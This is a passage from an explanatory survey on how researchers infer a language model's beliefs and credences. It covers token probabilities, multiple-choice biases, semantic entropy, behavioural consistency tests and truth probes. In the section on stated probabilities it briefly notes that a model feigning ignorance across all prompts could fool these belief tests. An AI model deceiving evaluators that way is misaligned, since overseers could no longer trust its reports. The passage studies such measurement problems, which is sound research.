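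In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states because they had built the source. Without that knowledge, a good linear fit would not identify the alternatives. Suppose someone believes that a busy pump carries either hot or cold water each hour, at random and with equal probability, and that the temperature doesn't affect the sound. His ideal credence in "busy with hot water" is then always half his ideal credence in "busy". If a linear map recovers 0.68 for "busy", he can halve its weights and constant to get a map that recovers 0.34 for "busy with hot water". He would find credences about the water's temperature in a network that had never received any evidence about it.

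## From next-token probabilities to what a language model expects

To look for credences in a network's activations, researchers first had to know which hidden states the credences were about. A language model also outputs a set of credences directly. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. Exactly one token comes next, so the vocabulary is a partition and the probabilities add up to 1. If the text already exists, anyone can check which token came next by reading on.

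A language model's next-token probabilities are the clearest case of a machine's expectations. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use the logarithmic scoring rule on a vast amount of text, adjusting the model to raise the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The rule is proper, so a model gets the best score if its probabilities match how often each token follows in text of that kind. An observer doesn't need to offer the model bets or assume anything about its goals to learn what it expects.

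### From tokens to strings

The probability of a longer string is a product, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. If x is the text so far and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the tokens that follow, then

P(w₁w₂…wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Suppose the text so far is "The patient phoned her". The model gives "family" a probability of 0.1. After "family", it gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6, and after "doctor", it gives a special token that ends the text a probability of 0.5. The probability that the continuation is exactly "family doctor" is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03.

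The end token makes "family" and "family doctor" mutually exclusive. Without it, any text that begins with "family doctor" also begins with "family". *BEAVER* (2025) proves that the probabilities of all complete strings add up to 1, provided the model is certain to stop eventually. Complete strings therefore form a partition too, and the model has a credence in anything a reader could check in the text. For example, its credence that the text will contain the word "doctor" is the total probability of all complete strings that contain it.

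Multiplying token probabilities makes long strings improbable. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001. Researchers often compensate by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), while conceding that it has little theoretical justification. The adjusted numbers needn't add up to 1, so researchers have to rescale them before treating them as credences.

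### One meaning, several strings

Now suppose the text is "Her sister passed her exams and now works as a", and the model gives these probabilities to the complete strings that could follow:

| String | Probability | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lawyer" | 0.30 | Lawyer | 0.30 |
| "doctor" | 0.25 | Medical doctor | 0.45 |
| "physician" | 0.20 | | |
| "teacher" | 0.25 | Teacher | 0.25 |

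The most likely string is "lawyer" only because English has two common words for a doctor, which split the probability, and one for a lawyer. The most likely meaning is that the sister is a doctor, so an observer who takes the top string as the model's belief gets it wrong.

Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). In their example, a multiple-choice question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and so rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". They also report that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when they wrote the right answer as "U.S. of A."

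Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability after a short, uninformative piece of text:

score(y) = P(y | full text) / P(y | short text).

In the example, the short text could be "works as a". If "lawyer" has a probability of 0.15 after that text, "doctor" 0.05, "physician" 0.04 and "teacher" 0.25, the scores are 2, 5, 5 and 1. Both medical words now score higher than "lawyer", and sharing probability between them doesn't lower either score. But the scores aren't credences. They add up to 13, and they measure the factor by which the full text raised a word's probability, not the resulting probability. If the full text raised "midwife" from 0.0001 to 0.001, "midwife" would have the highest score, 10.

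Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 question sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It had the best accuracy, or tied for the best, on about 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. On one set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. It did worse than simpler methods on a few other sets, including one that mostly tests whether a continuation makes sense on its own.

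They also checked that competition between strings was the cause. One set of questions asks about causes, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Holtzman and colleagues reversed these questions, so that the model scored the same string, in this case "the bar closed", after each possible cause. With only one string to score, the corrected and uncorrected methods gave identical results. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original version, but made almost no difference to the log probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed one.

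### Likely text or a suitable answer

Adding up synonyms gives 0.45 for "doctor", but this is still a credence about how the text will continue. It is a credence about the sister only if people write about such things accurately and in proportion to how often they occur, which they often don't. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

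Training for conversation changes what the model's probabilities represent. After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of helpful replies, then reward it for replies that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. They reward a single reply, not a set of probabilities. Wagner and Abend give the example of a user asking the model to predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the developers reward only correct predictions, the reward works like the improper scoring rule for rain forecasts, and the best model gives "heads" a probability of 1, though its credence in heads may well be 0.7.

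The same shift occurs with questions about language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a pretrained model should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often it comes next in real text. If a user quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, a model trained to answer well should give "are" a probability close to 1.

Many researchers have reported that conversational models are overconfident, because the probability of a model's answer is higher than the share of such answers that are correct. Wagner and Abend call this a category error because the two numbers are not supposed to match. They recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, but concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

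Their argument is about ideal models. In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities, so its output probabilities fall between a description of likely text and a choice of the best answer. An observer who sees 0.9 on "heads" doesn't know how much of that is credence and how much is policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz faced the same problem of inferring a belief from a choice without knowing the decision rule.

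### Giving the model a list

One way to get from strings to alternatives is to show the model a lettered list of answers and ask for a letter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that this largely removes competition between synonyms. Strings outside the list can't change which option wins if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, "whirlpool bath" would still win even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle". When they showed the options and two worked examples to models trained to follow instructions, synonyms could have affected the answer to at most 5% of the questions. In that setting, Holtzman and colleagues' correction tended to lower accuracy.

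But a letter stands for a position on the list as well as an answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off and chose A in all four orders of the options. The option in position A got 0.56 of the probability when it was "electrical", 0.56 when it was "solar" and 0.68 when it was "light". These can't all be the model's credences, because they add up to 1.8 and credences in rival answers can't total more than 1.

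Older studies found that the order of the answer options had large effects. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites one in which reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the test. Recent large models are much less sensitive to order, at least on questions that are easy for them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when researchers shuffled the options on the LSAT, frontier models such as GPT-5 changed their answers on only 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. Small models changed their answers on 25% to 30%, about equally often for better and for worse.

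GPT-5 got almost 99% of these questions right, so there was little room for order to matter. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a 2026 experiment by Tamba, who could detect a preference for particular positions only in models with an accuracy of roughly 60% to 95%. Order can still affect large models' answers when no option is correct. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models from three companies policy questions with the options in random order. On two-option questions about arms control, the GPT model chose the option in one position 62% of the time, while Gemini split almost evenly. On questions about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, none of the models favoured either position. A model that favours a position on one topic but not on another probably has weaker preferences between the options on the first topic. The share of answers for each option in a single order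 doesn't show this.

An observer can average over all the orders of the options, and *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) describes earlier work that made answers independent of order with almost no effect on accuracy. The answer can still depend on other features of the format, even a space at the end of the question, according to research cited in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026). *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared asking for a letter with scoring the full text of each option. On tasks that require completing a passage, asking for a letter lowered accuracy considerably, and worked examples recovered only part of the loss.

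True-or-false questions let the observer ask about one alternative at a time, so the alternatives do not need positions on a long list. However, the answers may not be consistent with each other. A model might give "true" a probability of 0.6 for "the sister is a doctor" and 0.7 for "the sister is a lawyer", and the observer would have to decide how to turn these into credences that add up to 1.

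### What the options add

A list of answer options seems to do more than reveal what a model already believes, because removing it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on medical questions in September 2026. When they withheld the options and had another model judge the free answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two largest drops were in models specialised for medicine.

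Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a smaller gap for six chatbots that could search the web. They asked the chatbots about that day's news with and without five answer options. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower without the options on average, and 11 to 13 points lower for the best systems.

Some of the difference comes from the questions. A question written for four options may have several defensible answers without them, and the list shows how specific the answer has to be. A judge may also reject a free answer that is nearly right. But the options themselves supply evidence about which answer is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular tests without seeing the question at all. *Gated Against One Model,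 Open to the Next* (2026) found the same with legal questions, and moving the right answer to each of the four positions barely changed the result, so averaging over option orders doesn't solve this problem.

Memorization seems to explain less of the models' accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions in training, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

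*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models' answers to the same calculations with and without multiple-choice options, and reports cases that are awkward for belief ascription. When a model's answer without options was far off, it often computed the same wrong value with them and then picked the nearest option. Sometimes it even wrote that its value wasn't on the list. An observer who saw only the chosen letter would ascribe to the model a belief in the correct value, although the model had just computed a different one.

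The same thing can happen with the sister's profession. If the list contains only "lawyer", "teacher" and "nurse", the model will choose "lawyer". Its credence in "lawyer" is 0.30, but the list omits "doctor" and "physician", which together get 0.45. A list yields credences only if it is a partition, and the observer has to know enough about the subject to write one.

### Building the list from the answers

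The opposite approach is to let the model answer freely and work out the alternatives afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues did this to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, so that it gives a different one each time. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, and collect the answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Another language model judges this. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", for example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together.
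3. Add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

If c is a group and s is a string in it, the calculation is

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every s in c,

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over every group c.

SE stands for semantic entropy. In the sister example, with logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.99 bits over the four strings and 1.54 bits over the three meanings. The difference is the model's uncertainty about whether to write "doctor" or "physician". When a developer doesn't disclose the probabilities, the observer can estimate them for each group from its share of the sampled answers. If ten answers were three "doctor", two "physician", three "lawyer" and two "teacher", the estimates for the three groups would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

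Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts mistakes, using models from 2023 on trivia, biology, arithmetic and other questions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would rank as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over strings scored 0.691. The probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false scored 0.698.

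These models had been trained for conversation, so the result bears on Wagner and Abend's argument. Evidently the samples still reflect some of the model's uncertainty after such training. If the training had turned every answer into a fixed best guess, the samples would all agree and their spread would predict nothing. But the test depends only on how the answers rank. It would give the same score if every model's true credence were much lower than the share of its samples, so it doesn't establish that the model believes a group with 0.45 of the probability to degree 0.45.

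Semantic entropy also misses consistent mistakes. A model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy of its answers will be close to zero. This is a defect when the measure is used to detect errors, but not when it is used to ascribe beliefs, because beliefs can be false.

### Where grouping breaks

Two answers can overlap without being equivalent. One question in Farquhar and colleagues' tests asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The groups aren't rival alternatives, since both answers can be true.

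For some later tests, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This fixes the BSkyB case, but "1998" now matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. Their original procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If "1998" comes first, all three answers can end up in one group, but if "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" starts its own group. The credences would then depend on the order of the samples.

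Researchers can also settle such cases by instruction, but their instructions differ. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells the grouping model to separate any answers that differ in date, number or specificity. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, tells it to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but to separate those that recommend different drugs. The medical study's instructions conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs in the same class. The study calls the grouping of open answers "inherently underdetermined", because it depends on phrasing and level of abstraction. The problem that credences depend on the choice of alternatives isn't limited to language.

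Hedged answers are hard to assign to a group. Wagner and Abend ask whether "probably heads" should count as "heads". If it does, a model that always replies "probably heads" has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that always replies "certainly heads", even though the first reply expresses uncertainty.

Longer answers contain many claims, and two biographies of the same person may agree on some and not on others. Resampling a sentence doesn't help much, because the model may describe the person's family one time and profession the next. That variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention rather than about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into separate claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies across questions. On 150 claims, 45 of them false,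 about 21 people, this detected errors better than asking the model directly. When it failed, the main reason was that the questions didn't always target the claim. For short answers the method needs no list of alternatives, but for long ones a person or another model has to supply the questions.

Vague questions are harder still, because a model can be sure of every relevant fact and still give varied answers. If asked "When did the king die?", a model that knows when George V and George VI died may answer 1936 half the time and 1952 the other half, for an entropy of one bit. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) confirms that the entropy and variety of the answer groups tend to rise with the ambiguity of the question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore has the model generate clarifying questions, groups them by meaning and calculates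 the entropy over the groups. This estimates how many ways the model can interpret the question. To find out what the model believes about either king, the observer still has to ask about that king by name.

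## Testing whether one belief explains behaviour in different contexts

A language model's measured credence can change with the order of the options, whether options are listed at all, and how an observer groups free answers. An observer who measures a credence in only one way can't tell whether it guides the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about each unknown in sixteen ways and tested whether one hidden number could explain all the answers. They use the interpretationist idea that a belief should help an observer predict what a system does, but leave open whether language models really have beliefs.

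### Sixteen questions about each case

Each unknown has two possible values, and the cases come from three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game between AI models, as one of the other players would have seen it up to a certain turn. The unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
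- **Social science.** The model reads the materials for two conditions of a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average outcome is higher in the first condition.

Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each domain and gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, sixteen prompts about each case. In three of the prompts, the model has to estimate how likely the unknown is, once as a number, once by choosing one of five probability ranges, and once by choosing one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other thirteen, it has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

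One of these decisions comes with no further instructions. The other twelve present four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three framings each. For the 20% threshold, the first prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second is a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth taking above the same threshold, 1/(4 + 1). The third describes missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A model that minimises expected loss should give the same answer to all three.

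### One number per case

Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind a model's answers about each case is a number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its credence. When a prompt asks for a probability, the reported number varies randomly around z. When it asks for a decision, the chance of "yes" is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases in a domain. Together they determine a threshold, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The size of β determines how sharply the model's choices change around it. With a threshold of 0.2, the chances of "yes" are:

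| z | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | More than 0.999 |

Weak models behaved more like the middle column, and strong models came closer to the last.

The researchers used about four fifths of the cases to fit α and β for every prompt. For each remaining case, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. Suppose a model's answer is "yes" at the 5% and 10% thresholds and "no" at 20% and 33.3%. If its fitted thresholds match the instructions, z is probably between 0.1 and 0.2, so an observer would expect a reported probability of roughly 0.15.

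Without restrictions such as requiring β to be positive, one number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of answers, and a number with four decimal places can give each pattern its own code. A z of 0.3141 could stand for "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the rest, and 0.3142 for the reverse. Some value of z would then match any machine's decisions perfectly, so a perfect fit would be no evidence of belief.

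If β is positive for every prompt, the model must rank the cases in the same order under every prompt. If it is more likely to screen one patient than another, it must also be more likely to bet on that patient. A model that screened patients by age but placed bets by blood pressure would break this rule, and no single z would predict both kinds of decision well.

Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions, one with a more flexible curve for each prompt and one with two hidden numbers per case, but neither predicted noticeably better. The weak models' unpredictability therefore looks more like noise than a second belief that the simple version missed.

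### How well the number predicts

The researchers predicted all thirteen decisions from the three probability answers, then predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. A concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

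These predictions still relied on earlier examples of each prompt. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder gave all the framings the same α and β and used the threshold τ that each prompt implied:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

They could then fit the formula to two framings and predict decisions in the third, do the same with domains, or do both at once. For the strongest models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models degraded considerably more. This is the most impressive result in the study, since an ordinary statistical predictor trained on kidney patients would be no use for predicting decisions about werewolves.

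An observer may be able to use one stated probability instead of sixteen answers. In the best models, that probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of a z inferred from all the other answers. Performance here is concordance above chance (0.5), so if z gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

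Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen of a model's answers. This excluded few cases for most models, but it excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the model's behaviour in the excluded cases may have been less orderly.

### Shifted thresholds

The scale of z comes from the probabilities that a model states. On this scale, the strongest models' thresholds were close to the ones in their instructions. Weaker models' thresholds often depended on the framing, and tended to be higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Such a model might state a 60% probability of winning a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, and still refuse it, although accepting maximises expected points whenever the probability of winning is above a third.

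Smolin and Wilder don't treat this as proof that the model has no belief. If the model refuses such bets systematically, an observer can still predict its bets from z by using a higher threshold. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that vary sensibly from case to case but aren't held directly as probabilities. They also note that reluctance to bet could be rational risk aversion. An observer who saw only the bets, like the one watching the two delivery robots, couldn't distinguish this reluctance from a low credence. An observer who also has the other framings and the stated probabilities can compare the bets with them.

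### Does the stated probability guide decisions?

Inferring z does not involve the true answers. Wilder had earlier worked on tests that do use them, which Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. These tests check whether a probability that a model states could be the belief behind its decisions, without assuming anything about how heavily the model weighs different errors.

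One test is whether a model's stated probability is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about the unknown outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to have the disease, and diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100. If 0.3 were its whole belief about every patient, its choice of those 20 would be unrelated to who has the disease, and about 6 of them should have it. If 15 do, the diagnoses contain information that is missing from the stated probabilities.

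The test assumes that the value a model places on a decision depends only on the decision and the true state. A model might instead place less value on diagnosing young patients, and if young patients are seldom ill, this preference would make its diagnoses more accurate. Yamin and colleagues count any such pattern as part of the model's belief, because no observation could distinguish the preference from a belief.

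The other test is whether a model shifts, as its stated probability of disease rises, towards actions that are relatively better if the patient has the disease. The models could also decline to diagnose, and the researchers didn't know where that option ranked, so they checked whether any ranking of the actions fitted the pattern.

Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models diagnosed heart disease, diabetes and the causes of fever and crying in children. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the true state from the stated probability, with and without the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. In nine combinations,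 decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the results were also compatible with no movement. Decisions moved in the wrong direction in the remaining combination, Llama on fever.

A model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some approximately rational agent that believes what the model states. Yamin and colleagues prove that no further test is possible without either access to the model's internals or assumptions about its preferences. They acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same weakness. If an AI pretended to be ignorant in all sixteen answers, as Flint feared, the observer would find a z that fits the pretence.

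### Bets against stated confidence

Earlier experiments gave much less favourable results. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first measured each model's confidence that certain events would happen. Then they told it the probability implied by a forecasting site and asked it to bet up to $100 to maximise a stated utility function. No model chose the side favoured by its own confidence more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not.

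Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool described as reliable. The models used the tool somewhat more when they were less confident, but for some models the relationship was close to zero. Finally, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should defend the answers it is confident in and reconsider the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than small open models. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy poorly predicted how consistently it acted on that confidence.

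The betting result seems to contradict Smolin and Wilder, who could predict bets well. The difference is probably partly due to their testing newer and stronger models, since they too found that weaker models bet inconsistently with their stated probabilities. The two studies also use different standards. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best bet given the model's stated confidence. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder fitted each threshold to the data, so a model that bets only at overly generous odds can still be predictable. Their test with unseen framings uses the thresholds implied by the instructions, so it is closer to Pal and colleagues' standard.

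Another difference is that the forecasting site's probability is evidence about the event, whereas the odds in Smolin and Wilder's bets aren't evidence about the patient. This doesn't fully explain the bets on the wrong side, though. If a model has a credence of 0.7 and learns that the site gives 0.25, it may well lower its credence to 0.4, but "yes" is still the better bet at those odds. I suspect some models confused a likely event with a good bet. If a model has a credence of 0.6 and the site gives 0.8, the better bet is "no", but a model that backs the more likely outcome will choose "yes". Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but that check wouldn't reveal this mistake because both sides are equally likely.

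Pal and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they consider plausible. The methods for measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. Models were more consistent in the test with challenged answers when asked to state their confidence at the end of their first answer. This suggests that a credence may guide a model's later behaviour better once the model has written it down.

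Other studies disagree in a similar way about whether models act on their stated confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models offered contracts to attempt tasks were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. They accepted a contract when the chance was above a fairly stable threshold, and all were risk-averse. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models mostly keep answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is high, even when their stated confidence is so low that abstaining would be better. Both can be true, because a model may apply a threshold consistently without moving it far enough when the stakes change. In that case, its mistakes come from its decision rule rather than its beliefs.

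*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by telling the model what utility function to use and choosing tasks for which the correct probabilities are known. This works to the extent that the model adopts the utility function, which the weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested didn't reliably do.

### Coherence between beliefs

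Each of Smolin and Wilder's cases concerns a single unknown. A model could act consistently on its credence in that unknown even if the credence didn't fit with its other credences. Yamin and colleagues tested this separately. A patient's probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. For example, suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient smokes, and puts the probability of disease at 0.4 if he does and 0.1 if he doesn't. Without knowing whether he smokes, it should state

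0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

If the model states 0.25, its credences are incoherent, although it may still screen the patient and bet on him exactly as a credence of 0.25 requires. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor trained on the same tasks. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

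Updating on new evidence is another part of coherence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule when it uses different methods to incorporate evidence into its credences. Some methods came close to the rule, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about probabilities are wrong.

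Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A patient who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the disease. Now suppose a model gives the first two figures correctly but wrongly gives the positive rate among healthy patients as 50%. Bayes' rule applied to the model's figures gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. If the model answers "about 50%" when asked directly for the patient's chance of having the disease, that answer is correct but inconsistent with its other figures. The direct answer is probably the better one to use for predicting the model's decisions.

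*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule than smaller ones. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models from several families and release years fail to update accurately unless they reason first, even in a simple setting with an exact answer. It also found that credences measured in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as adding up to 1 or being equal for equivalent claims, though stronger models mostly follow these rules within one dialogue.

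### The model or the conversation

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain in one conversation and 0.6 to dry weather in another. These credences are incoherent only if the same entity holds both. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree. Wilder raises the question of whether there is one believer or several when a model adopts different personas, or characters. One could think of the model as a platform that simulates several agents, or as one agent that has its own beliefs whichever character it adopts.

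Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's credence two conversations share. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without stating a probability. They collected five such passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half the variance in the stated probabilities for a given case was due to which passage preceded the question. This would happen, for example, if the answers after one passage averaged 0.2 and those after another averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average.

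The same model generated these passages from the same evidence, and they differed only because the model's output is partly random. An observer who wants to predict the next answer in a conversation should therefore use the reasoning already in it. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder put all sixteen prompts after each passage and predicted some of the answers from the others. Predictions were usually better, sometimes substantially, when they used answers that followed the same passage rather than a different one. But answers that followed a different passage still predicted much better than chance.

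The half applies only to the variation within a single case. Much of what distinguishes a healthy 30-year-old from a sick 70-year-old will be the same in every conversation. The main study depends on this consistency, since each of its sixteen prompts asked the model to reason afresh before answering. The study's z is roughly what those separate conversations had in common. It seems reasonable to ascribe that common part to the model and the rest to the individual conversations.

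In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss which entity, if any, should count as having a language model's mental states. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that never changes during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate because one conversation may run on servers in several places and one chip may serve many conversations at once. They consider the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, the strongest of the candidates philosophers had already proposed.

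The philosopher Jonathan Birch also rejects the virtual instance. He argues that only the transcript and the model's fixed weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer also draws on stored results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These links could carry something like a belief forward even when the text doesn't express it.

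David Chalmers raises a different objection, that a company may switch models partway through a conversation. He therefore identifies the individual with the whole thread, including every model that takes part. On the virtual-instance view, such a conversation involves more than one mind.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates: a persona within a single conversation and a persona of the model across conversations. They base these on evidence that models have stable internal directions corresponding to personas. Smolin and Wilder's method could help compare how useful the candidates are for prediction. If answers given under one persona predicted that persona's answers in other conversations, but not the answers of other personas in the same model, an observer would have a reason to ascribe beliefs to the persona. Smolin and Wilder's experiments varied only the reasoning, so they don't show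 which candidate is more useful for prediction.

### Conditions on internal representations

Behavioural tests like these don't say what inside the model plays the role of z. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** It should mostly match the truth on matters where we would expect the model to know the answer.
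- **Coherence.** The credences it assigns should fit together, so that a high credence in a claim goes with a low one in its negation.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, so that the model doesn't represent truth one way for geography and another for arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its answers.

Accuracy is required, even though beliefs can be false, because an observer needs some cases in which he is fairly sure what the model believes. Well-known facts are the best cases available. Yamin and colleagues present their decision tests as a version of the use condition, but they measure use from outside, without altering any representation inside the model.

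Most attempts to find such a representation use truth probes. Researchers collect statements they know are true or false, record the network's activations for each, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels add outside information, which makes the result harder to interpret as the model's own belief. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities might detect how often a city appears alongside its country in the network's training text. That explanation becomes less plausible if the probe also works on arithmetic, so transfer between subjects is a test of uniformity.

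Results on whether probes transfer between tasks are mixed. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes to tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Probes trained on different tasks had little in common and failed to transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by Bao, Zhang and colleagues, reported that probes trained on simple statements also worked on negated statements and question answering. Not every model had a consistent direction for truth, but more capable models tended to have clearer ones. The two results concern somewhat different things, since the first paper's probes were trained to detect whether the model will answer correctly and the second's to detect whether a statement is true. A model may make a mistake it cannot recognise, in which case there is no belief for a probe for correct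 answers to find.

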